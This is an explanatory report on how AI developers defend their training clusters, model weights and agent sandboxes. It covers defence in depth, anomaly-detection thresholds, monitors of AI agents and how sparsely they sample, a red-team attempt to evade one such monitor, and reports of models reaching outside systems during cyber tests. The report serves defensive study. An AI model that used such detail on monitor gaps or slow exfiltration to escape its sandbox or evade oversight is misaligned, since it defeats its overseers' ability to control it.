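# Layered security and anomaly detection for AI development environments

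## What is being protected, and how layers and alarms work

An AI development environment is the collection of computing clusters, code repositories, data pipelines, test sandboxes and staff machines that a company uses to build, train and evaluate AI models. Its most valuable product is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the files containing them has the model. Developers protect these environments with defence in depth, meaning several protective layers so that the failure of one does not expose the asset, and with monitoring that raises an alarm when activity matches a known attack or differs from normal activity. Both ideas come from ordinary computer security and are much older than today's AI companies. They are hard to apply to a training cluster because researchers there legitimately move enormous files, run new code and launch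 automated jobs in batches.

### One training run, from raw data to stored weights

A training run starts with data: engineers collect text, code and images, clean them and write them to the cluster's storage. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out that developers often scrape this material from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so much of it is not exclusive to them. Tampering is probably a bigger worry than theft at this step, because someone who can write to the data pipeline can plant examples that change what the model learns.

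Code also needs protection. Researchers log in through front-end machines and write the programs that define the model's architecture and control its training. Those programs are valuable, and so is the knowledge of which experiments worked. The programs are also small, and RAND judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights partly because an engineer can memorize it and many staff need to know it. Repositories and laptops also hold credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens, that give access to other systems. The code itself depends on software written by other people. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions one data-mining application with 150 software dependencies. An outsider who alters a dependency can get into the cluster without logging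 in.

A scheduler, the program that allocates machines to jobs, then starts the training. From this point, computing time is also an asset, because an intruder can divert it to their own jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a typical run as a small warm-up on text, a main stage on a broad corpus, a stage with more mathematics, code or images, a stage with longer inputs, and sometimes a final stage on selected data. Engineers keep changing the code throughout the run, and each change is an opportunity for sabotage.

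During training, the job saves checkpoints, which are snapshots from which training can resume after a failure. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Its storage is designed for a 70-billion-parameter model that trains on 256 of those GPUs and writes a multi-terabyte checkpoint every hour, which adds up to at least 48 terabytes a day. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that hour, so each is a copy of the model that someone could steal. Evaluation jobs load more copies onto other machines to test the model, and the finished weights eventually go into storage and onto the servers that answer users.

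RAND treats the weights as the main target for theft because training a model costs far more than running it. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but might infer it from the structure of the weights.

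### Who might get in

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to state operations with very large resources. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by capability and rated eight of the methods as likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. These ratings are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and several said that most state operations they knew of had never become public.

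There was near consensus that insiders who misuse their legitimate access are a serious risk. Guo and colleagues also include careless insiders, who cause damage unintentionally. A compromised software package poses a different risk because the attacker has no account and the malicious code runs with the permissions of whichever researcher installed it.

AI agents, meaning models that run commands, edit code or submit jobs on someone's behalf, are a newer case. An agent can go outside its task, for example by reading files it had no reason to read or trying to access a machine beyond its sandbox. None of RAND's 38 methods covers this, since its AI-specific entries concern people who attack a model or attack through one. To a security team, such an agent looks most like an insider because it already holds valid credentials.

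### The layers

An intruder with a researcher's password meets the identity layer first. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft set of rules for research clusters, calls for a second proof of identity besides the password at the point of entry. The final version, published by Guo, Licata and colleagues in May 2026, has 60 security controls adapted to such clusters, and its stated aims include protecting AI models.

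If the intruder gets past the login, isolation should limit where they can go. Guo and colleagues divide a cluster into four zones: an access zone where users log in, a management zone where administrators run the system, a computing zone and a storage zone. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Least privilege limits the intruder further by giving each account only the access its work requires. Under NIST's draft, users can reach only the computing machines that the scheduler has assigned to them, and they can read files but not log in to the storage servers. Administrators also keep separate accounts for ordinary work under the draft. Egress control limits where data may leave the environment, or how fast.

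Those four preventive layers block actions whether or not anybody is watching. Logging and detection don't block anything, but they let someone respond by locking the account, cutting off a machine or cancelling the stolen keys. Their value therefore depends on detection delay, the time from an intruder's first action to when the defender recognises the intrusion. RAND's view is that most well-resourced attackers persist for years before discovery. Detection is still needed because preventive controls check permission, and the insider, the thief with a working login and the straying agent all have permission, so only their behaviour can reveal them.

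Counting layers can flatter a design. Guo and colleagues warn that administrator rights on one computing machine may, depending on the configuration, amount to administrator rights across the whole cluster. NIST's draft lets users who have passed the second identity check move between machines under the same identity without repeating it. That is sensible for people trying to work, but it also means that an intruder who clears one barrier may have cleared several. Some never meet the barriers at all. RAND gives a category of its own to routes around the main security system, among them extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places, and a forgotten checkpoint would be exactly that. (RAND also built five security levels from its list, each a benchmark for holding off a stronger class of attacker.)

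### How an anomaly detector works

Anomaly detection means raising an alert when activity differs enough from a learned or stated baseline. The example that follows uses invented figures for the volume of data one researcher's account downloads from cluster storage each day.

The system first collects telemetry: the records of logins, processes, network traffic and file access on which all detection works. Here it needs only the storage log showing how much each account read. From the last 30 working days it builds a baseline, an average of 40 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a day from that average) of 15 gigabytes. Each evening it scores the new day by its distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

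score = (today's volume − 40) / 15

It reports an event when the score exceeds the alert threshold. With a threshold of 4, any day above 100 gigabytes triggers an alert to the security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts. An analyst there triages the alert, deciding whether it deserves investigation and how urgently. She checks which files the account read, where they went and whether a scheduled job explains the volume. If she is still unsure, she calls the researcher.

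Suppose this account can access the 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Four kinds of day show the four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Day's volume | Score | Alert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 55 GB | 1.0 | No | True negative |
| The researcher also fetches a new 90 GB test set | 130 GB | 6.0 | Yes | False positive |
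| An intruder also copies all the weights at once | 180 GB | 9.3 | Yes | True positive |
| An intruder copies 10 GB of them a day for 14 days | 50 GB | 0.7 | No | False negative |

The detection rate is the share of malicious days that raise an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless days that do. Security teams would call the 130-gigabyte day a benign trigger, because the alert correctly flagged an unusual download but the download was legitimate. Since intrusions are rare, most alerts can come from harmless days even when the false positive rate is low.

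Setting the threshold at 7 would avoid flagging the researcher and still catch the hurried thief. To catch the patient thief on an average day of slow copying, the threshold would have to drop below 0.7. If the account's daily volumes follow a bell curve, about one harmless day in four would then set off the alarm, which is too many for any security team to tolerate. The team would do better to use another measurement, such as whether the account has opened the weight files before.

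Rule-based detection, by contrast, raises an alert when activity matches a described pattern of attack, such as a known password-stealing program starting up or a hundred failed logins within a minute. The analyst learns at once what matched, which makes triage easier. But it can only catch attacks that someone has already described, so a thief who logs in with a valid password and downloads files may match no rule. A fixed limit of 100 gigabytes a day for every account is a form of anomaly detection, even though it looks like a rule, because it defines what is normal rather than describing an attack.

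Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out the general design. A system that follows it keeps profiles of users' past behavior, matches each new log record with the appropriate profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. The design does not depend on the type of computer, the weakness an attacker exploits or the kind of intrusion. Many later detectors follow it, including rule-based ones.

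### Why research clusters are hard to baseline

Anomaly detection assumes that normal activity will resemble past activity, but AI development work changes often. One 1,000-GPU training job at ByteDance stopped and restarted repeatedly, making 28 separate runs in ten days. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes over three months on a platform that handled 778,135 training jobs. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long such jobs take to start, describes teams trying an idea, dropping it if improvement does not come quickly, and starting the next. An unfamiliar program that stops abruptly and restarts with changes is therefore routine. NIST's draft acknowledges that a list of permitted software may be impractical where users write and compile their own, because someone would have to update it continuously.

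The ByteDance team also recorded 5,506 jobs that hung, and found that when a job fails just after a code change, it is difficult to tell whether the code or the machinery is at fault. A failure caused by a saboteur's edit would be just as difficult to diagnose.

RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right at the outer boundary, provided few legitimate transfers leaving the environment are as large. Size helps much less inside the cluster. Konishi and colleagues designed their storage to move about 100 gigabytes a second, so the 140 gigabytes of weights in the example are equal to about a second and a half of traffic at that rate, and to less than a tenth of one hourly checkpoint. Monitoring can be difficult at the boundary too. NIST warns that the flows to and from the access zone can overwhelm standard network monitoring tools, and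 suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original passes unhindered.

Automated work comes in bursts. Evaluation jobs typically need fewer than four GPUs each, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), and researchers submit many at once to use spare capacity. A detector that counts file reads could flag one account as automated theft because it launched dozens of short jobs that each load a model. The mix of jobs also changes over time. On the Japanese cluster, which a single project had to itself, use shifted from large jobs to medium-sized ones as initial training gave way to refinement, so a baseline from the first month would have described the later months badly. These workload studies show how much variety a baseline has to accommodate, but they measured performance and did not count security alerts, so they don't show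 how many false alarms would result.

Security testing is the most awkward case. Developers test whether their models can find and exploit weaknesses in computers, and they hire people to attack their own defences. The telemetry from these tests contains network scans, password guessing and attempts to run forbidden code, so the rules correctly fire here too. A team tired of these alerts can silence them for the test machines, but this could hide an agent that strays outside its task during a test, because it would start from those same machines.

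Telemetry is also thinnest where the weights are. Guo and colleagues note that computing machines often exchange data directly between their memories, which can bypass the operating system's kernel and its protections, and that the equipment's speed and novelty make suspicious activity hard to detect. Because logs grow so fast, NIST's draft ranks the zones by how much detail to record. Management comes first and access second, followed by storage and then computing, the two zones that hold the weights.

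The management zone is much easier to baseline. Only administrators may enter it, NIST recommends that they use one approved path, and users' own software may not run there, so a strange login or an unknown program deserves attention. For the rest of the cluster, the scheduler's records help because they show who requested which machines and when. A detector that can look up the job behind a five-terabyte write, rather than relying on the write's size alone, has a fair chance of recognising a checkpoint.

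## What AI developers and standards bodies have published about their defences

Most of what outsiders know about the defences of leading AI companies comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the clusters on which the company trained its models in June 2024, and is now dated. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) appeared with Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under a stricter set of its own rules, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Both companies announced further changes in August 2026, after their models had got into other organisations' computers during security tests. The publications cover controls that were already running, others that were partly built, and others that the companies only hoped to add.

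### Logins and approvals

In 2024, the outermost layer of defence for OpenAI's computing clusters, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, included Microsoft's identity service. The service detects anomalous logins and can require more proof from a user when a session looks risky. Behind the login, a program called Kubernetes managed the jobs on the machines. OpenAI assigned accounts roles that limited what they could do in Kubernetes, and an automatic check on new jobs restricted their privileges and network access.

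OpenAI required more than one person to approve access to the storage that held model weights. An internal service called AccessManager sent each request to the approvers named in a policy, and permission to use sensitive resources expired after a set period unless somebody renewed it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest specific roles to staff seeking access, to steer them away from broad ones, and a person checked the suggestions.

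Anthropic had a similar system running by May 2025. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to help detection as well as prevention, because there are fewer accounts with access to monitor. Any unapproved read of the weight files would also be suspicious, whatever its size. This might expose a thief who copies a little each day, unless the thief had also obtained approval.

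In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described ten current controls on model weights. Several make a stolen login less useful. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights, and the cloud refuses sensitive operations from unapproved networks. A thief with a valid access token would therefore have to work from inside an approved network, where the company's monitoring is more likely to detect them.

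Anthropic says ASL-3 should stop attackers including hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes state operations aimed specifically at the company and "sophisticated insiders", which it defines broadly as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A researcher who can file an access request is therefore outside the standard's scope. The second approver may still stop her, but Anthropic does not claim that its defences would.

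RAND's five security levels offer a scale for such statements. A developer at the first level can hold off amateurs. The second level covers professionals looking for easy targets, and the third covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers standard operations by leading state hacking agencies, and the fifth covers their top-priority operations. No developer has to meet these levels. On monitoring, RAND first advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of systems, and to control and monitor access to those systems.

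On this scale, Anthropic's scope is closest to the third level, but it excludes the insiders with the most direct access to the weights. Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic thinks no frontier developer, itself included, can yet protect weights against sophisticated insiders or against states with new attack chains.

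### Software and test sandboxes

In 2024, OpenAI used gVisor, a program that adds isolation around running software, for some higher-risk tasks. Several people had to approve changes to the code that configured its clusters. An automatic process enforced the expected settings with every change, usually several times a day, so an intruder's quiet alteration probably wouldn't have lasted long. OpenAI allowed exceptions where research required them, with other controls to compensate, but didn't say how many there were. A year later, Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as work to do.

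By then Anthropic allowed only programs on an approved list to run on employee devices, a control called software allowlisting. This avoids the difficulty that NIST saw on research clusters, because laptops run a smaller variety of software. Malicious attachments are also a more likely way into a laptop than into a cluster. Anthropic credits allowlisting, together with detection software on the same devices, with blocking "less sophisticated malware". This modest claim is probably accurate.

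Code review is the main protection against sabotage. Since 2025 Anthropic has required cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive repositories, and extra reviewers for some of them. By February 2026 a Claude model also compared the stated purpose of a change with its actual effect. Automatic tests checked that new infrastructure code had not broken security rules, such as a ban on traffic between two particular machines. Anthropic conceded that research code enters the main codebase less consistently than infrastructure code. These checks therefore cover less of it, even though it is the code that changes fastest.

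A test sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can run commands without reaching anything else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced stronger sandboxes for every job that runs code from a model or another untrusted source, and for software that an attack could compromise while it processes a model's output. OpenAI had "started implementing" its new requirements, with the strictest set for Astra, its most capable model at the time, and for all work related to cyberattacks. Many of those jobs could not yet meet the requirements and stayed paused. The company was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing accounts' permanent privileges.

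Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks later, concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer, the environment's configuration, to contain models during evaluations. The year before, Anthropic had reported more than 100 new security controls and described the main ones. Those controls protected the model weights but did little to contain a model being tested in someone else's sandbox. Anthropic had been hardening its own systems since early April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

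Anthropic now uses several layers of defence for cyber evaluations instead of one. It has moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and asked every outside organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices require a sandbox that has no internet connection by default, which the tester verifies before each evaluation. The prompt lists the targets and actions that are in scope. A monitor given this scope checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and it ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic reports that external cyber evaluations have resumed under these practices and that it also follows them internally.

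### Limits on what can leave

OpenAI's egress controls in 2024 blocked all outgoing traffic from its research environment except to addresses on an approved list. Private connections to cloud services kept the list short. This stops a thief from sending files to an arbitrary server, but it does less against one who can misuse an approved destination.

Anthropic added a limit on how fast data can leave its secure environment. It calls this one of its more unusual and experimental controls, and the control was "preliminary" in May 2025. Because model weights are large, a thief needs either a long time to copy out a whole model or so much bandwidth that Anthropic can detect the traffic and block it. The company expects to set the limits low enough over time that removing the weights before anybody notices becomes very difficult, even for an intruder who has taken over many of its other systems.

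A limit on how fast data can leave the environment gives the detection system more time to catch a theft. Its usefulness depends on both the limit and the detection delay. Anthropic has not published either figure, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take or whether an alarm would come first. To set a limit, engineers had to find out which data left the environment and why. Anomaly detection needs the same information to establish a baseline, and Anthropic says this work improved its detection and response.

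One of the ten controls in the February 2026 Risk Report stops users from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which prevents at least one kind of forgotten copy. The hardening effort that Anthropic began in April 2026 included a default block on all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters, much like the one OpenAI had described in 2024. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that compromising a single job or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

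Anthropic is still planning for complete isolation. In 2025 it wrote that it might eventually have to keep model weights on networks with no outside connection, but in May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. Anthropic (2026) reported in an October 19 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals, that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity. It plans to deploy systems for running models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include matching physical security, and the company has published no productivity figures.

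### Logs and alarms

The published designs give less detail about detection than about other defences. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had a "mosaic of detective controls" behind its other layers, but it deliberately withheld the details. The secrecy is reasonable, since an intruder who knows the alert threshold can stay under it. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the controls cover the computers themselves or mainly the logins and the network edge.

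Anthropic listed more components of its defences in 2025. It collects security logs centrally and analyses them automatically, raises alerts for anomalous and suspicious activity, monitors the network continuously with intrusion detection systems, and uses honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a file or server that no legitimate user has any reason to open. Its normal traffic is close to zero, which avoids most of the difficulty of establishing a baseline for a training cluster. Anthropic did not publish how many decoys it uses or whether anyone has accessed one.

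In February 2026 Anthropic added that some of its monitoring systems come from vendors and some from its own security team, and that they aim to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders. They might also catch a misbehaving AI model, but they weren't designed to. The August report again lists central monitoring with anomaly detection among the same ten controls. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but ai.rud.is points out that the public version redacts the caveats and doesn't identify the six controls. Readers therefore can't tell whether anomaly detection has a caveat.

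In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was improving how it collected and monitored security logs, and was investing in automated attacks by its own models to test its boundaries continuously. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of individual machines so that it could see unexpected behaviour as it happened. Neither company said what share of its machines or events it covered before or after these changes.

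Anthropic has the largest detection project, which aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. The company wants complete, central records of all its critical AI development activities, and wants to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It also aims to complete "a strong majority" of an unpublished list in a broader programme to harden internal systems by July 1, 2027. When Anthropic introduced the roadmap, it described the contents as public goals on which it would grade itself, "not hard commitments".

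Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of older versions of the roadmap, lists candidate research projects from February 2026, including an assessment of how feasible AI-assisted anomaly detection already was. In April the company chose two other projects, the isolated environment and a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such a check would reveal an intruder who had swapped or altered the model. The prototype runs on live traffic, and the company now signs all of its internal model output. So far it has found one harmless glitch this way, which suggests that the false alarm rate is low, but the detection rate is still unknown.

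OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a companion to its architecture post, recommended six security measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists them as trusted computing for AI chips, network and customer isolation, better data centre security, AI-specific audit programmes, AI for cyber defence, and resilience with continuous security research. OpenAI was working on them at the time and has since put some into practice, notably network isolation and the use of models to test its own defences.

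### Legal duties and voluntary standards

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article that creates this duty does not specify a detection rate, a maximum detection delay or which logs to keep. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act.

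The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows what a company's paperwork under the code might look like. It is written as an imaginary developer's policy, with blank sections to fill in, and draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. It is a drafting aid with no legal force, and METR cautions that it may not fully match the code.

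California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. Each company is then held to its own description, so a vague description is easier to comply with than a precise one.

NIST's security overlay for research clusters, including its advice on which zones to log in most detail, is guidance that a private AI company doesn't have to follow. Much the same is true of the standards Anthropic is certified against, such as ISO 27001 for information security. Auditors check whether the company has a working security programme, but the certificate doesn't include a detection rate.

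In its policy for ASL-3, Anthropic once expected between 5 and 10% of employees to work on security, but it set no numerical target for results. In May 2025 the share was 5.2%, counting roles adjacent to security.

### Monitors for AI agents

Ordinary security logs show that an account opened a file or contacted a machine. When an AI agent is using the account, the developer can also read the agent's instructions, its commands and often its written reasoning. Both companies use AI monitors to check this material, and the published figures for this monitoring are much better than those for intrusion detection.

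Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated this monitoring on its internal use of frontier models and on large runs of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. The monitoring did not cover every job in which a model used tools. In the new system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

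OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for any use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity, with stricter rules for the most serious alerts. It has set no public target for detection delay, which starts earlier, with the agent's first bad action.

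Anthropic has mostly reviewed its agents' records afterwards, and only part of them. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 figures vary greatly by type of traffic.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent set-ups | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
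| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These shares limit the detection rate. If the 0.2% sample is random, a single harmful action in that traffic has a 99.8% chance of going unread, however good the monitor is. Long sessions offer more chances of detection, and about half of the text from agent set-ups reached the monitor that sees both prompt and output. Anthropic acknowledged that some agent use was not monitored at all and that there were simple ways to disable monitoring, which it described only in the unredacted version. At the end of August it reported extending after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

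Anthropic has added a real-time classifier to its evaluations, because next-day monitoring cannot stop an action. The classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, though some of those stayed paused until staff could review them or a newer version was ready.

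Human review is a weaker part of this system than it appears in the diagrams. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, normally asks the user before running a command that is not on their approved list. Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost nothing that employees review is malicious and they stop being careful. Most employees approved code changes and simple commands automatically. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

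### Test results and outside reviews

The February 2026 Risk Report contains the rare case of a published detection rate. At that time Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The company tested it on four sets of attack transcripts, which are records of sessions in which an agent does something harmful:

- On 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, the monitor flagged 91%.
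- On 37 simple attack transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it flagged all of them.
- On 46 from researchers who worked with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, it flagged 98%.
- On five real sessions that staff had edited by hand to include an attack, it flagged all five.

The first result has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The last test is the most realistic but the least informative, because a monitor that catches only 55% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Anthropic called the whole exercise an early pilot. Whoever edited the real sessions had not repeatedly adjusted them to get past a monitor, which a determined attacker would do.

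In live use, the monitor produced roughly 10,000 positives a week. A second model discarded what looked like common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 positives. Anthropic did not test the second model. The 91% counts an attack as caught if the monitor flags it, even if the second model would then discard it and the attack would be missed in practice. Neither the monitor nor employees found anything in real use that would have contributed significantly to the dangers the company was looking for, so nearly all the positives were presumably harmless. The false positive rate is unknown because Anthropic did not publish how many harmless actions the monitor looked at.

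*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI policy research institute GovAI, also criticises the missing filter test. It then examines OpenAI's main figure, that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. That test is easy to pass if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of use, and the share of artificial attacks that reach human review. Anthropic's August figures largely provide the first. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about such monitoring, so it evidently found no equivalent from Google DeepMind.

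Outsiders have looked more closely on a few occasions. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. This is the most useful outside test of monitoring that either company has disclosed, because the tester was actively trying to evade the system. The public account omits the success rate and the details of the remaining vulnerabilities. METR (2026) also received unpublished evidence for its separate review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

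Developers have published even less about conventional security tests. Before June 2024, a consultancy carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, on OpenAI's research environment, but OpenAI published no findings. Anthropic said that auditors of its first ASL-3 design had made important suggestions, but it gave no details. It has, however, published a full comparison of automated and human attacks on its biological weapons filters. In October 2026 it reported that its automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Those filters screen conversations with a model, so the result does not show whether Anthropic would detect someone stealing from its computing cluster.

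Companies that publish figures may not fully explain what they cover. After its models had reached outside systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman who had demanded information about the incidents, complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents.

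An absence of alerts can also mean that the monitoring is switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its outside contractors, roughly 50,000 people who generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces the gap to a setting that disabled both blocking and logging. The filters recorded no flags from those contractors, and nobody noticed the problem for eleven months. Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. That check was possible only because it had stored the conversations separately from the alerts.

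## The mathematics of a single alarm threshold

The 91% detection rate and the 10,000 weekly positives of Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code both depend on its alert threshold. A lower threshold would have raised both numbers. Every detector that scores events has this trade-off. The short probability calculation that doctors use to interpret medical tests also shows how a detector can catch nearly every attack and still be useless to the people who read its alerts.

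### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a detector on a research cluster scores every event, such as a login or a file read, by how unusual it is. In this illustrative example, the scores of harmless events form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Malicious events tend to score higher, and their scores form a bell curve with an average of 4.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14. The two curves overlap between roughly 1 and 4, so a researcher fetching a new test set and a thief quietly copying files could get the same score.

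The alert threshold is a vertical line on this graph. The share of the malicious hill to the right of the line is the detection rate, and the share of the harmless hill to the right is the false positive rate. With the line at 2, the detector catches 98.7% of malicious events but also flags 2.3% of harmless ones. With the line at 5, it flags only about three harmless events in ten million, but it misses 65% of the malicious ones. Moving the line always makes one error rarer and the other more common. To reduce both, the team needs a better measurement that moves the hills further apart.

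The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. As Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) note in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, a rule-based detector usually has only one point because it has no threshold to adjust.

Every ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The diagonal between those corners is what a team would get by raising alerts at random. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that a sensible curve has no dips. If it had one, the team could do better than the detector does inside the dip by choosing at random between the settings on either side.

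The area under an ROC curve is a common summary of a detector's performance, but it is a poor guide here because a busy cluster could use only the settings with a false positive rate below 0.1%, which occupy the first thousandth of the horizontal axis. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, reject the area as a measure of effectiveness because a detector's value also depends on the cost of mistakes and how often attacks occur.

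Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic. Extreme but harmless events, such as checkpoints of several terabytes, are far more common in real clusters than a bell curve predicts. A team that set its threshold at 5 would probably see more false alarms than the calculation predicts, so it should count alerts on its own logs before relying on the formula.

### From detection rate to precision

An analyst who opens an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. The share of alerts that are real is the precision, and it depends on the base rate as well as the two rates on the ROC curve. Call the base rate p, the detection rate D and the false positive rate F. Out of N events, N × p are malicious, and the detector flags N × p × D of them. The other N × (1 − p) are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − p) × F of those. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts gives Bayes' rule:

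precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Let p be the fraction of events that are malicious, D the fraction of malicious events the detector flags, and F the fraction of harmless events it flags. Since intrusions are rare, p is tiny and 1 − p is almost 1. For at least half the alerts to be real, F can be no larger than about p × D. If one event in 100,000 is malicious and the detector catches every malicious event, it can raise at most about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events to meet this condition.

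In his main argument, Axelsson applies this formula to a small office network with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumes that the network produces a million log records a day, that one or two people a day try to break in, and that an average intrusion affects ten records. With two intrusions a day, 20 records in a million are malicious, so p is 0.00002.

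Axelsson found that even with perfect detection, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision falls to 58%. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the network has 100,000 events a day, so this false positive rate produces only about one false alarm a day. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to about 2%. Precision therefore depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms.

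His argument depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate, and he had little evidence about that. He assumed that a lone security officer could tolerate at most half of all alarms being false. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in the alarm at that rate. The attack frequency was also his own estimate. The formula holds whatever the right numbers are, and he expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records while intrusions probably won't increase as quickly.

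Intrusions are so rare that the absence of an alert is almost always correct. On Axelsson's network, a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of records correctly and catch nobody, so overall accuracy is a useless measure of a detector. Erbacher (2022) returns to Axelsson's argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and asks researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. That seems sensible, since there are many more false positives.

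### A cluster with ten million events a day

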